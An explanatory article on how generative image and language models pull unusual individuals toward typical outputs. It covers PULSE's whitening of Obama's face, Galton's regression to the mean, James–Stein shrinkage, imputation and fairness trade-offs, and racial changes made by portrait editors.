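# How generative models pull atypical individuals toward the population average

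## What does it mean to pull an unusual case toward the typical one?

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing on a probability distribution it has learned from examples. People use these models to write stories and draw pictures, and also for tasks that have a right answer, such as restoring a damaged photograph, summarizing a document or predicting what a particular person would say in a survey. Problems often arise in the tail, the rare part of the distribution, where the output for an unusual case can look like a more typical one.

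In a well-known example from June 2020, somebody fed a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into PULSE, a program that turns blurry faces into sharp ones, and it produced a white man's face. Pixelated pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came back looking white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020).

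PULSE searches for a realistic face that fits the blurry input, because the original detail is gone. As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) describe in *PULSE*, a face generator called StyleGAN generates a face, and the program keeps adjusting it until it shrinks down to the same pixels as the input. Many different faces can meet this test, since shrinking an image 32-fold in each direction reduces every 1,024 pixels to one. The white man's face matched the input pixels but was wrong in everything they did not determine.

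PULSE's creators wrote that the program produced white faces much more often than faces of people of color, and that it had probably inherited this bias from StyleGAN's training data. The artist Mario Klingemann suspected the program's search method instead. Using the same StyleGAN model and the same pixelated image of Obama, he got more varied faces, including more non-white ones, just by starting the search from different random points. The bias could therefore come from what the generator has learned or from how the program picks one output from the many that match the pixelated image.

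### Prior, evidence and the choice of one output

In probability theory, the prior is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers before it has any evidence about the case. The posterior is the set it assigns after combining the prior with that evidence.

*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) works through the arithmetic with pets. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs and 20% are cats, and a blurry picture fits a cat twice as well as it fits a dog. Multiplying each animal's share by its relative fit gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for dog and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for cat, so the probability of a dog is 0.8 out of 1.2, or two thirds. Dog is still more likely even though the picture looks more like a cat. Cat becomes more likely only when the picture fits a cat more than four times as well as it fits a dog.

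What the program does with that two thirds matters a lot. A best guess is a single output chosen to minimize expected error, and here it is "dog", every time. Posterior sampling draws an output at random from the posterior, so it gives a dog two times in three and a cat the rest. The best guess turns a 67% probability into 100% of the output. (If the error to minimize is squared pixel difference, the best guess is the posterior's mean. Menon and colleagues show that this mean is a weighted average, pixel by pixel, of all the sharp images that fit, which is why older sharpening methods gave smeared faces.)

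Language models have priors too, and they are easiest to see when there is no evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) asked models for a coin flip in 50 wordings, and every model favored heads. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave models random strings of letters and asked how far each "cipher" had shifted the alphabet. No answer was better than any other, but each model clearly favored some. Cheng and colleagues caution that a prior here, as throughout this subject, summarizes how a model behaves and doesn't imply that the model performs Bayesian calculations internally.

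In summarization, the evidence is the document, and the prior is what the model has learned about how similar documents usually go. The prior doesn't cause every bad summary. In a hand check of 100 unsupported statements, *HALoGEN* (2025) found that 83% of the errors by stronger models came from misprocessing the document and only 17% from bringing in an outside fact. The prior may still contribute to the 83%, because a model can misread a document in a way that favors the usual story.

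Prediction works the same way. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied "digital twins", which are language models that receive one person's answers to over 500 questions and then answer new questions as that person. They treat the base model, which has no information about the person, as the prior and the twin as the posterior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from the base model's and by 0.252 from the real person's. Peng and colleagues call the twins overly "shrunk" toward the base model. Some shrinkage (moving an estimate toward the group average) is good statistics when the evidence is weak, so whether the twins shrink too much depends on how much 500 old answers reveal about a new one.

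Strong evidence should outweigh the prior, and sometimes it does. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) had models estimate lengths and distances. Some models' estimates drifted toward the middle of the range, but very accurate models showed little drift. Models can also detect the evidence and still follow the prior. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) gave models screenshots in which one of several repeated elements broke the pattern. In many cases, the models described the odd element in their written reasoning, even estimated its value correctly, and then dropped that value in favor of the pattern.

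### What counts as a pull

A pull toward the typical is an error that moves the output away from the true case and toward the common one. Its direction distinguishes it from some related effects that often go by the same name.

A model pulls an unusual case toward the typical one when it replaces the unusual features with more common ones. Lower accuracy on rare cases is a related but broader problem. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested vision models on objects without their usual surroundings and found lower scores across the model families it tried. If an image showed a toaster in a forest, for example, a model might miss the toaster entirely or report a tree stump in its place. Both are errors, but only the second replaces the unusual object with one that belongs in a forest. An accuracy gap includes both kinds of error without distinguishing them.

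Producing too little variety is also a different problem from pulling an individual case toward the typical one. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and measured the chance that two randomly drawn characters share a name. Without any remedy, it averaged 7.3%, with names like Elara and Elias recurring often. This overproduction of a few common outputs is called mode collapse. But a request for a story has no correct character name that Elara could replace, so there is no individual case to get wrong. A model can also pull individual cases strongly while its outputs stay varied, as a program would if it turned every cat into a different dog.

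Another form is stereotyping, where the output moves toward the average of a person's group. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 artificial respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey. The two models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer expected from someone with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the expected answer for their own profile, so the models' answers were more typical of the group than those of its real members.

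Stereotyping can move a prediction away from the population average. Say the national average on some question is 5 out of 10, churchgoing farmers average 8, and one churchgoing farmer answers 5. A model that predicts 7 for him has moved him toward his group's average and away from the national one.

### Average of what?

So "typical" needs a reference population, and the candidates disagree more than one might expect.

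Image models often draw clocks showing a time that is typical of advertisements but rare on working clocks. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the images, all three clocks showed 10:10. A working clock is within the range Cazzaniga counted as 10:10 about 1% of the time. Watch advertisements have shown this time for decades, and the models presumably learned it from such photographs in their training data, though Cazzaniga's design does not trace the cause.

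Drawing a clock at 10:10 is a default when the user requests no time, and becomes a pull toward the typical case when the user requests a different one. When given other times in digits, the 20 current models in Cazzaniga's study drew 43% of the dials correctly and set 25% to 10:10, which was about 44% of the wrong dials. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also varied the requested time and reports 10:10 on 26% to 48% of the readable clocks from four models. However, two of the current models in Cazzaniga's study, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly from text alone.

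Writers skip what everybody knows and dwell on the unusual, so unlikely events take up more room in text than in life, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains. For example, the news mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common, an example that *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats from earlier work. A model that learned from text how often things happen could therefore produce rare things too often. How much this still happens is less clear. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large language models for the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome at least some kinds of this reporting bias.

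Human taste is another standard toward which models can pull cases. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of faces from 23 image generators with their ratings of photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and every generator averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points, although no prompt had mentioned looks. Generators that drew faces at random from the real population would not produce this gap. Developers tune many of these systems toward images that people like, which is a plausible reason for the higher ratings, but the study could not separate the effect of this tuning from that of changes in data and design.

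Programs that score images can have a similar bias toward the typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes programs that rate a prototypical but wrong image above a correct, less typical one. The paper uses "prototype" as psychologists do, so a robin is a more prototypical bird than a penguin.

Sometimes models favor an output that matches none of these averages. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in about half. The name Elias was 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels, and it was rare in web text too. For the one model whose training data is public, only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words, so the words weren't typical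 of those stories either.

### Three tests that can disagree

The most direct test is to check whether a model turns more unusual cases into typical ones than the reverse. Jalal and colleagues trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then used PULSE to restore blurry pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs. At a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels, it turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, 123 of 125 dogs became cats and 1 of 500 cats became a dog, so the effect was not specific to cats. Posterior sampling from the mostly-dog generator made a roughly even number of errors, 70 on cats and 59 on dogs.

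Sampling makes the number of errors in each direction roughly equal, but the minority still has a much higher error rate. Those 70 errors were among 125 cats and the 59 among 500 dogs, so a cat had a 56% chance of coming out as the wrong species, against 12% for a dog. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

For answers on a scale, the spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's outputs divided by that of the real cases. A ratio well below 1 means that the outputs vary much less than the real cases. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared language models' predictions with real survey answers and found median ratios of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets. In the fourth, a US election survey, the ratio was 0.99, so the predictions varied almost as much as the real answers.

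The remaining test is whether the model predicts how each person differs from the average. This means subtracting the average human answer to a question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction for that person, then comparing the two differences. In the election survey with the near-perfect spread, the squared correlation between these differences was only about 11%. The model's answers varied about as much as people's did, but their differences from the average mostly didn't match those of the individuals being predicted.

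In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo answer a question on a 0–10 scale, and three models predict their answers.

| | Real answer | Model that shrinks | Model that shuffles | Model that always says 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cleo | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread ratio | – | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | – | 1.3 | 4 | 2 |
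| Correlation with real deviations | – | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |

The shuffling model outputs exactly the right three numbers and hands each to the wrong person. Its average and spread are perfect, and anyone who looked only at the overall distribution would approve it. Yet its average error is twice that of the model that says 5 to everybody. (Other shuffles give other correlations; over all six possible orders they average zero.)

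The shrinking model shows the pull most clearly, moving both Ana and Cleo toward the middle. Its correlation is still a perfect 1, because it ranks all three people correctly and only understates how far apart they are. A correlation can't rule out a pull, so one has to check the size of the deviations as well as their order.

Further training can move a real model from one of these columns toward another. Ahn and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's survey answers. This training raised the typical spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of the variance in people's question-specific deviations that the predictions captured fell from 4.31% to 1.71%.

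## When is guessing closer to the average correct, and who loses by it?

When evidence about a person is weak, moving a guess toward the average is often the best choice. It lowers the average error across a population, but it can increase the error for people who really are far from average. The statistics behind this are much older than generative models.

### Tall parents and their children

Galton (1886), in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the men's scale, and averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. On average, tall parents had tall children and short parents had short children, but the children's heights were only two-thirds as far from the population average of 68¼ inches as the mid-parent heights were. For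 example, children whose mid-parent height was 3 inches above average were about 2 inches above it.

Galton thought that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are average on the whole, and compared the effect to pouring water into wine. But his table also worked backwards. Starting from the children, he found that their mid-parents were only one-third as far from average as they were. Ancestry can't explain that, since parents don't inherit from their children. Imperfect correlation explains both results: an unusually tall person usually has several causes of height working together, and a relative shares only some of them. (The two fractions differ because averaging two parents makes mid-parents less varied than individuals.)

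Statisticians now call this regression to the mean. Cases that are extreme on one noisy measure are, on average, less extreme on another. Someone with the top score on a noisy test will probably score lower next time, even if they haven't changed.

### How far to move a noisy score

A forecaster should therefore discount an extreme observation, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is:

estimate = mean + *k* × (observation − mean)

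*k* = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD). The true variance measures how much people actually differ, and the noise variance measures how much one person's score would vary on repeated testing. If the measurement is perfect, *k* is 1 and the estimate equals the observation, while a nearly uninformative measurement makes *k* close to 0 and everyone's estimate close to the mean. If the true values and the noise both follow a bell curve, this estimate is the posterior mean, which minimizes expected squared error.

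Suppose a trait averages 100 with an SD of 15, and a test of it adds noise that also has an SD of 15. Then *k* is 225 / (225 + 225) = 0.5, and someone who scores 160 gets an estimate of 130. Only about 1 person in 30,000 has a true value of 160 or above, so a score of 160 comes from a true value of 130 and 30 points of luck much more often than from a true value of 160 and no luck. Among people who score 160, the true values average 130, and only about 1 in 400 has a true value of 160 or higher.

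People whose true value is 160 have scores that average 160, because luck raises some and lowers others. Their estimates therefore average 130, which is 30 points too low. An estimate of 130 is still right on average for people who score 160, and the score is all a forecaster has to go on.

Shrinking a score halfway to the mean halves the noise, which cuts the expected squared error from noise to a quarter, 225 / 4 = 56.25. But it also halves the person's real distance from the mean, *d*, which adds a squared error of (*d*/2)². The expected squared error is therefore 56.25 + *d*²/4, compared with 225 for the raw score. Across the population *d*² averages 225, so the shrunken estimates have an average squared error of 56.25 + 56.25 = 112.5, half that of the raw scores.

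Shrinkage does harm when 56.25 + *d*²/4 is more than 225, which happens when *d* is more than 15 × √3, or about 26 points (1.73 SDs). In a bell curve, about 8% of people are farther from the mean than that.

| True value | Average estimate | Expected squared error, raw score | Expected squared error, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 225 | 56 |
| 115 | 107.5 | 225 | 112.5 |
| 126 | 113 | 225 | 225 |
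| 145 | 122.5 | 225 | 562.5 |
| 160 | 130 | 225 | 956 |

By the same algebra, shrinkage hurts anyone whose squared distance from the mean exceeds the noise variance plus twice the variance of true scores. A noisier test therefore hurts fewer people but pulls their estimates farther toward the mean. With a noise SD of 30, the threshold rises to 2.45 SDs, and only about 1.4% of people are beyond it, but someone whose true score is 160 gets an estimate of 112 on average.

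All this assumes that the forecaster uses the right *k*, and a low average error doesn't prove that *k* is right. In the original example, a forecaster who used 0.2 instead of 0.5 would have an average squared error of 153. That is worse than 112.5 but much better than the 225 for raw scores, so the method would look like an improvement. But 22% of people would be worse off than with their raw scores.

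More evidence helps the person at 160 without hurting anyone else. Averaging nine tests instead of using one reduces the noise variance from 225 to 25, which raises *k* to 0.9 and his average estimate to 154.

### Stein's paradox and Roberto Clemente

The example assumed that the forecaster already knew the mean and both variances. In practice, forecasters often have to estimate these from the same noisy data. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that, given one equally noisy measurement of each of at least three quantities, shrinking the measurements gives a lower expected total squared error than reporting them as they are, whatever the true values. Efron (2010) explains this result in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. The result holds even for quantities that have nothing to do with each other, which is why people call it a paradox.

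The version that Stein published with Willard James in 1961 multiplies every measurement by 1 − (*N* − 2)/*S*, where *N* is the number of quantities and *S* is the sum of the squared measurements, in units that make the noise variance 1. This factor estimates *k* from the data. On average, noise makes *S* larger than the sum of the squared true values by *N*. When *S* is not much more than *N*, the measurements are mostly noise and the factor is small. When *S* is much larger than *N*, the factor is close to 1 and the measurements hardly move, so the method is safe even if zero was a poor value to shrink toward. The expected total error is *N* minus the expected value of (*N* − 2)²/*S*, which is always less than the expected total error of the raw measurements, *N*.

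The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of an individual quantity can still get worse. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits divided by official at-bats) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They shrank each early average toward the mean of the 18 players, keeping only about 21% of its distance from that mean because 45 at-bats involve a lot of luck. The total squared error, calculated on rescaled averages, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

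Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an outlier to be difficult for the method. Clemente started at .400, the formula moved him to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron's 2010 chapter uses him as an example of someone whom the method shrank too drastically. But shrinkage did him almost no net harm, because his early average was .054 too high and the shrunken estimate was .056 too low. The chapter's slightly different version of the formula gives .294, which is .052 too low and so slightly better than no shrinkage. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since an average over 367 at-bats is itself uncertain by about .025. Shrinkage made the estimates for most of the other players more accurate, but not Clemente's.

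A simulation in the same chapter shows the harm more clearly. It uses ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00, and repeats the noisy measurements a thousand times. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine ordinary cases, but it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Efron and Morris also tested a compromise, the "limited translation" estimator. It moves each player's measurement toward the average as James–Stein does, but never by more than a set distance. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations of the noise, the largest possible expected squared error for any one player falls from 4.60 to 1.52 times the noise variance, and the method keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error.

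| | First 45 at-bats | Rest of season | James–Stein | Looser cap | Tighter cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .346 | .290 | .334 | .351 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .263 | .268 | .268 | .268 |
| Munson | .178 | .316 | .244 | .233 | .218 |
| Alvis | .156 | .200 | .239 | .208 | .194 |

The looser cap even gave a lower total error here than uncapped shrinkage. It cut the total error of the raw averages by a factor of 3.91, compared with 3.50 without a cap and 3.01 with the tighter cap.

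Both caps make Clemente's estimate much better and Munson's worse. Munson started at .178 and then hit .316, the second-best average of the 18, so his early record was mostly bad luck. A cap keeps the estimate close to a player's own record whether that record reflects skill or luck, and 45 at-bats aren't enough to tell which. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew how well he had hit in other years, which the formula didn't take into account.

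### Whose average, and how many real outliers?

Shrinkage also depends on the choice of comparison group. Efron's 2010 chapter gives the example of kidney function in 157 healthy volunteers. Kidney function tends to decline with age, so it makes sense to shrink a 55-year-old's score toward the level expected at 55 rather than toward the average for all ages, which includes many people in their twenties. A better-fitting group lowers the average error, but not the error for every person, as the earlier example of the churchgoing farmer shows.

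Evidence can also be stronger for some cases than for others. Efron and Morris estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's observed rate was 29% above expectation, but shrinkage reduced this to 3.5% because the measurement was very noisy. Another city's rate was 21% above expectation with much less noise, and its estimate was still 19% above, so it now ranked higher than the first. A person about whom little is known will get a more typical estimate than an equally unusual person with a long record, even from a forecaster who does everything right.

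The bell curve is also an assumption, and it affects outliers most. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) analyzes 6,033 genes, each with a noisy score for how differently it behaves in prostate cancer patients and healthy people. James–Stein shrinks every score by the same factor, so a score of 4 becomes about 0.9. When Efron used a more flexible method that didn't assume a bell curve, the same score became 2.555. The flexible method allows for a population in which most genes do nothing and a few have large effects. It therefore shrinks small scores almost to zero but shrinks large ones less, because they are fairly likely to be real.

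Nobody knows the true effects of these genes, so the example can't show which estimate was closer. It does show that much of the pull on an extreme case can come from the bell-curve assumption. The flexible curve also needs a lot of data. Efron notes that with 20 or fewer cases there would be little hope of seeing such detail.

### Best guesses vary less than reality

Even perfect shrinkage has a side effect on the group as a whole. The law of total variance splits the variation in the true values into two parts:

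variance of true values = variance of the best guesses + average variance left around them

The best guess here is the posterior mean. Unless the evidence determines every case exactly, some variance is left unexplained, so the best guesses vary less than the true values. In the test example, the true variance of 225 splits into 112.5 for the estimates and 112.5 left unexplained.

Galton found a version of this law when he asked why people don't all become average after a few generations. He answered that children of similar parents differ from each other, which restores the variation that regression removes. He measured spread as the distance from the average within which half of a group falls. For height, this was 1.7 inches in the population and 1.5 inches among children of similar parents. His equation uses the two-thirds rule and the smaller spread of mid-parents: (2/3)² × 1.7²/2 + 1.5²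 = 1.7², or 0.64 + 2.25 = 2.89.

The 0.64 comes from the forecasts one could make from the parents' heights. The spread ratio of these forecasts is √(0.64 / 2.89), or 0.47, so a population of Galton's best forecasts would be less than half as varied as the real children. Galton also designed a forecasting machine with pulleys and weights. Its pointer was 3 inches long, so it marked both a single best guess and a range that had an even chance of containing the child's height.

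If the best straight-line prediction has a correlation of *r* with the truth, its spread ratio is also *r*. The slope of the best line is *r* times the SD of the truth divided by the SD of the evidence. Multiplying this slope by the SD of the evidence gives the SD of the predictions, which is *r* times the SD of the truth.

A spread ratio of 0.5 is therefore exactly right for a predictor with a correlation of 0.5, and much too low for one with a correlation of 0.9. Dividing the correlation by the spread ratio gives the slope of the line that best predicts the true values from the guesses. A slope of 1 means the guesses have the right spread, a higher slope means they are too close together, and a lower slope means they are too far apart. The shrinking model in the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cleo had a correlation of 1 and a spread ratio of 0.33, so its slope was 3 and its guesses should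 have been three times as far from the average. Judging whether simulated survey answers have too little spread requires the same check.

### Why a good guess makes a bad simulated person

Statisticians face this problem whenever they fill in missing data. *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on filling in missing data (imputation), uses a set of daily ozone measurements with gaps as an example. Filling every gap with the overall average reduced the standard deviation of ozone from 33 to 28.7 and its correlation with sunlight from 0.35 to 0.30. Predicting each missing value from that day's sunlight instead raised the correlation to 0.39, because the filled-in values all lay exactly on the prediction line, as if sunlight determined ozone completely.

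With people in place of days, the second method produces stereotypes, and background looks more important than it is.

In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, Van Buuren (2026) simulated data in which the known variables explained about a quarter of the variation in an outcome, deleted half of the outcomes at random and filled them in with best guesses. This reduced the standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.82. Only 5.4% of all values in the completed data were above the level that 10% should exceed. Half of the data were still real, so under 1% of the filled-in values can have been that high. When high values were more likely to be missing, the share of all values above that level fell to 3.9%.

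The remedy is to add random noise of the right size to each prediction, which amounts to posterior sampling. In the same simulation, this restored the SD to 1.04 and the share of high values to 10.1%. It also doubled the squared error, because the true value and the random draw each differ from the best guess, independently and by the same amount on average, so their squared differences add. *Imputation is not prediction*, another section of the textbook, reports typical errors of 0.725 for best guesses and 1.025 for draws, a ratio of √2, as expected. Selecting a method by its error alone would therefore favor best guesses, even though they distort the data.

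The quality of random draws depends on the distribution they come from. In the ozone example, one draw was negative, which is impossible for a concentration. Filling each gap with a single draw also makes the data look more certain than they are, because the analysis then treats drawn values as measurements.

Donald Rubin's solution, multiple imputation, is to fill in the gaps in the dataset several times with different draws, analyze each version separately and combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the separate ones. Its variance is the average variance within the versions plus (1 + 1/*m*) times the variance between them, where *m* is the number of versions. Suppose five versions put the average of some quantity at 168, 169, 170, 171 and 172, each with a variance of 1. The combined estimate is 170. The variance between versions is 2.5, so the total is 1 + 1.2 × 2.5 =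 4, and the standard error is 2 instead of the 1 that any single version would give. A review, *Multiple Imputation* (2018), adds that if everyone analyzing a public dataset uses the same set of imputations, their results won't differ just because they handled the gaps differently.

Best guesses are fine for some purposes, such as when analysts only want to predict some other outcome from incomplete data. Filling the gaps with plain averages works in theory, and *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) found no clear downside on average in practice, although the best method varied with the pattern of missing data and the prediction model. The filled-in values become a problem when people treat them as a realistic population.

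Sampling from the posterior restores the population's spread, but it doesn't make estimates for unusual individuals more accurate. In the test example, the best guess for someone whose true score is 160 has an expected squared error of 956. A random draw from the posterior raises this to about 1,069, because the draw is centered on the same estimate and adds noise.

The same happens with yes-or-no questions. Say 1,000 people each have a 5% chance of holding some rare belief, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes them. The most accurate guess is "no" for everyone, which is right 95% of the time but produces a population with no believers. Drawing each answer at random, with a 5% chance of "yes", produces about 50 believers, the correct number, but accuracy falls to 90.5%. On average, only two or three of those 50 are people who really hold the belief.

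## What do image models do to unusual faces and bodies?

Errors in images are easy to check when the original is available. Researchers have compared originals with the outputs of models that restore blurred images, edit portraits and count the legs of altered animals. They have also disagreed about what causes the errors, starting with the case of a model that turned a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama into a white man.

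### The argument over PULSE

The Obama picture came from Face Depixelizer, an online tool that ran PULSE, according to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the man in the restored image as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning researcher, ran the code on a photo of himself and also got a face that looked white.

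Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed biased training data. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, was among the researchers who objected to this framing. She called it negligent not to have tested the program on people of color. Others pointed out that data that reflected the real population wouldn't solve the problem either. In The Verge's example, a dataset that matched the UK population would be mostly white, so a model trained on it would still do better on white faces.

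In a revised version of their paper, Menon and colleagues tested several explanations. To keep the faces realistic, PULSE searches only one region of StyleGAN's possible inputs, and that region might have excluded people of color. Changing the region's size had no apparent effect. The search might also have failed more often for some groups. On a racially balanced set of photographs, PULSE found a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 90% of Latino people. White people had the second-lowest rate of the seven groups, so failed searches were probably not the main cause.

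Menon and colleagues also tried many random starting points and reported that this didn't help, although Klingemann had found more varied faces that way with his own search method. Menon and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN itself produces white faces much more often than others. In an earlier analysis they cite, 72.6% of its faces looked white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% Black.

With shares like these, weak evidence is unlikely to outweigh the prior. The pixels would have to fit a Black face about seven times as well as a white one (72.6 / 10.1) for "Black" to be the more likely answer. Dark pixels are some evidence of dark skin, but a light-skinned face in dim light can produce them too.

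### Why the most accurate program can erase a minority

In an example from Jalal and colleagues, 80% of the animals are dogs. When a blurry picture fits a cat twice as well as a dog, the animal is still two-thirds likely to be a dog. If no picture fits a cat better than that, the most accurate program outputs a dog every time, even for the cats, and is right about 80% of the animals.

In their experiment, the training data represented the test population perfectly, since both were 80% dogs and 20% cats. PULSE still turned most of the cats into dogs and hardly any dogs into cats, so 34 of the 625 restored animals were cats, or 5% instead of 20%. When cats were the majority in both training and testing, only 3 of the 625 restored animals were dogs.

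Posterior sampling used the same generator but chose its outputs differently. It starts from random noise and takes many small steps toward images that are realistic and fit the blurry picture, adding fresh randomness at each step. With this method, 114 of the 625 restored animals (18%) were cats. Since the generator had learned from the same unbalanced data, the way PULSE chose its outputs caused most of the shortage of cats.

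The results at one-pixel resolution are a good check on the method. One pixel contains almost no information about the species, so a random draw should turn 80% of the cats into dogs and 20% of the dogs into cats, which is 100 animals in each direction. The actual numbers were 102 and 106.

### What random draws repair

Jalal and colleagues define four standards of fairness for restored images. They are easiest to understand with the same animals.

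| Standard | What it requires | Does posterior sampling meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | Cats stay cats as often as dogs stay dogs | Not in general |
| Proportional representation | The restored pictures have the same share of cats as the originals | Yes |
| Conditional proportional representation | The shares also match among animals whose blurry pictures are identical | Yes |
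| Symmetric pairwise error | As many cats become dogs as dogs become cats | Yes |

The errors are symmetric because the true animal and the drawn one are like two independent draws from the same posterior. If a picture has a two-thirds chance of being a dog, the chance that it is a dog but comes out as a cat is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the chance that it is a cat but comes out as a dog is also 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. As with the rare belief, random draws are somewhat less accurate than always choosing the more likely animal. For such a picture, they are right five times in nine instead of six.

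Equal numbers of errors still mean unequal risks when groups differ in size, as the earlier results for cats and dogs showed. With 80% dogs and 20% cats, equal numbers of errors make a cat's risk four times as high as a dog's.

Equalizing the error rates would instead distort each group's share of the output. If 20% of the 125 cats and 20% of the 500 dogs came out as the other animal, 25 cats would become dogs and 100 dogs would become cats, leaving 200 cats instead of 125. Jalal and colleagues prove that no program can achieve both equal error rates and the right shares when one group is a majority and the evidence can't fully separate it from the others.

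For two groups, training the generator on equal numbers of each and then sampling can equalize the error rates. But somebody has to choose the groups, and that choice affects what counts as an error. Restoring a South Asian person as East Asian is an error if these are separate groups, but not if both belong to a single group, "Asian". The success rate for white people can't equal the success rates for Asian people under both definitions. Posterior sampling doesn't need a list of groups, and it meets the other three standards however the groups are defined.

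Jalal and colleagues also restored 500 blurred faces and used an automatic classifier to sort them by age and glasses. Ten adults lost their glasses and eight gained a pair, so the number of people with glasses hardly changed. Of the 301 adults without glasses, 282 stayed in that category, compared with only 5 of the 10 children with glasses. Ten faces are too few for a precise rate, but the result fits the theory that sampling preserves each group's share of the population but often changes members of the rarest groups.

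On the Obama photograph, posterior sampling preserved more of his features than PULSE did. But it also used a different face generator, so the test with cats and dogs is better evidence about the selection method. Running the program again can produce a different face, but every result is invented, so none could identify a suspect.

### Edits that change the person

A program that edits a sharp photograph has far better evidence of how the person looks than one that restores a blurry photograph. The person's skin, nose and hair are all visible, so uncertainty about how they look hardly justifies changing them.

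*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editing models with public weights on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each model edited every portrait according to 20 instructions, such as presenting the person as a senior executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, for a total of 5,040 edits. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

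Two vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, compared each edit with the original. By their scores, 62% to 71% of the edits lightened the skin, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Skin was lightened in every group, so some of the lightening may have more to do with a brighter, retouched look than with race. The difference between the groups is better evidence of a pull toward the average.

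The judges also scored changes in apparent race from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Seo and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more, which include ambiguous cases:

| Person in the portrait | Average of the three editors | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
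| Black | 12.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Latino | 13.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Indian | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

White people almost never changed race, just as the majority animals almost never changed species. But the score doesn't record which race a person moved toward, so an Indian man who came out looking Latino would also count as a change. In Seo and colleagues' examples, faces do tend to get lighter. One editor turned an Indian man in his fifties into a surgeon with lighter skin and a narrower nose. When a Black woman was edited into a chief executive, her skin went from deep brown to medium tan and her hair texture changed.

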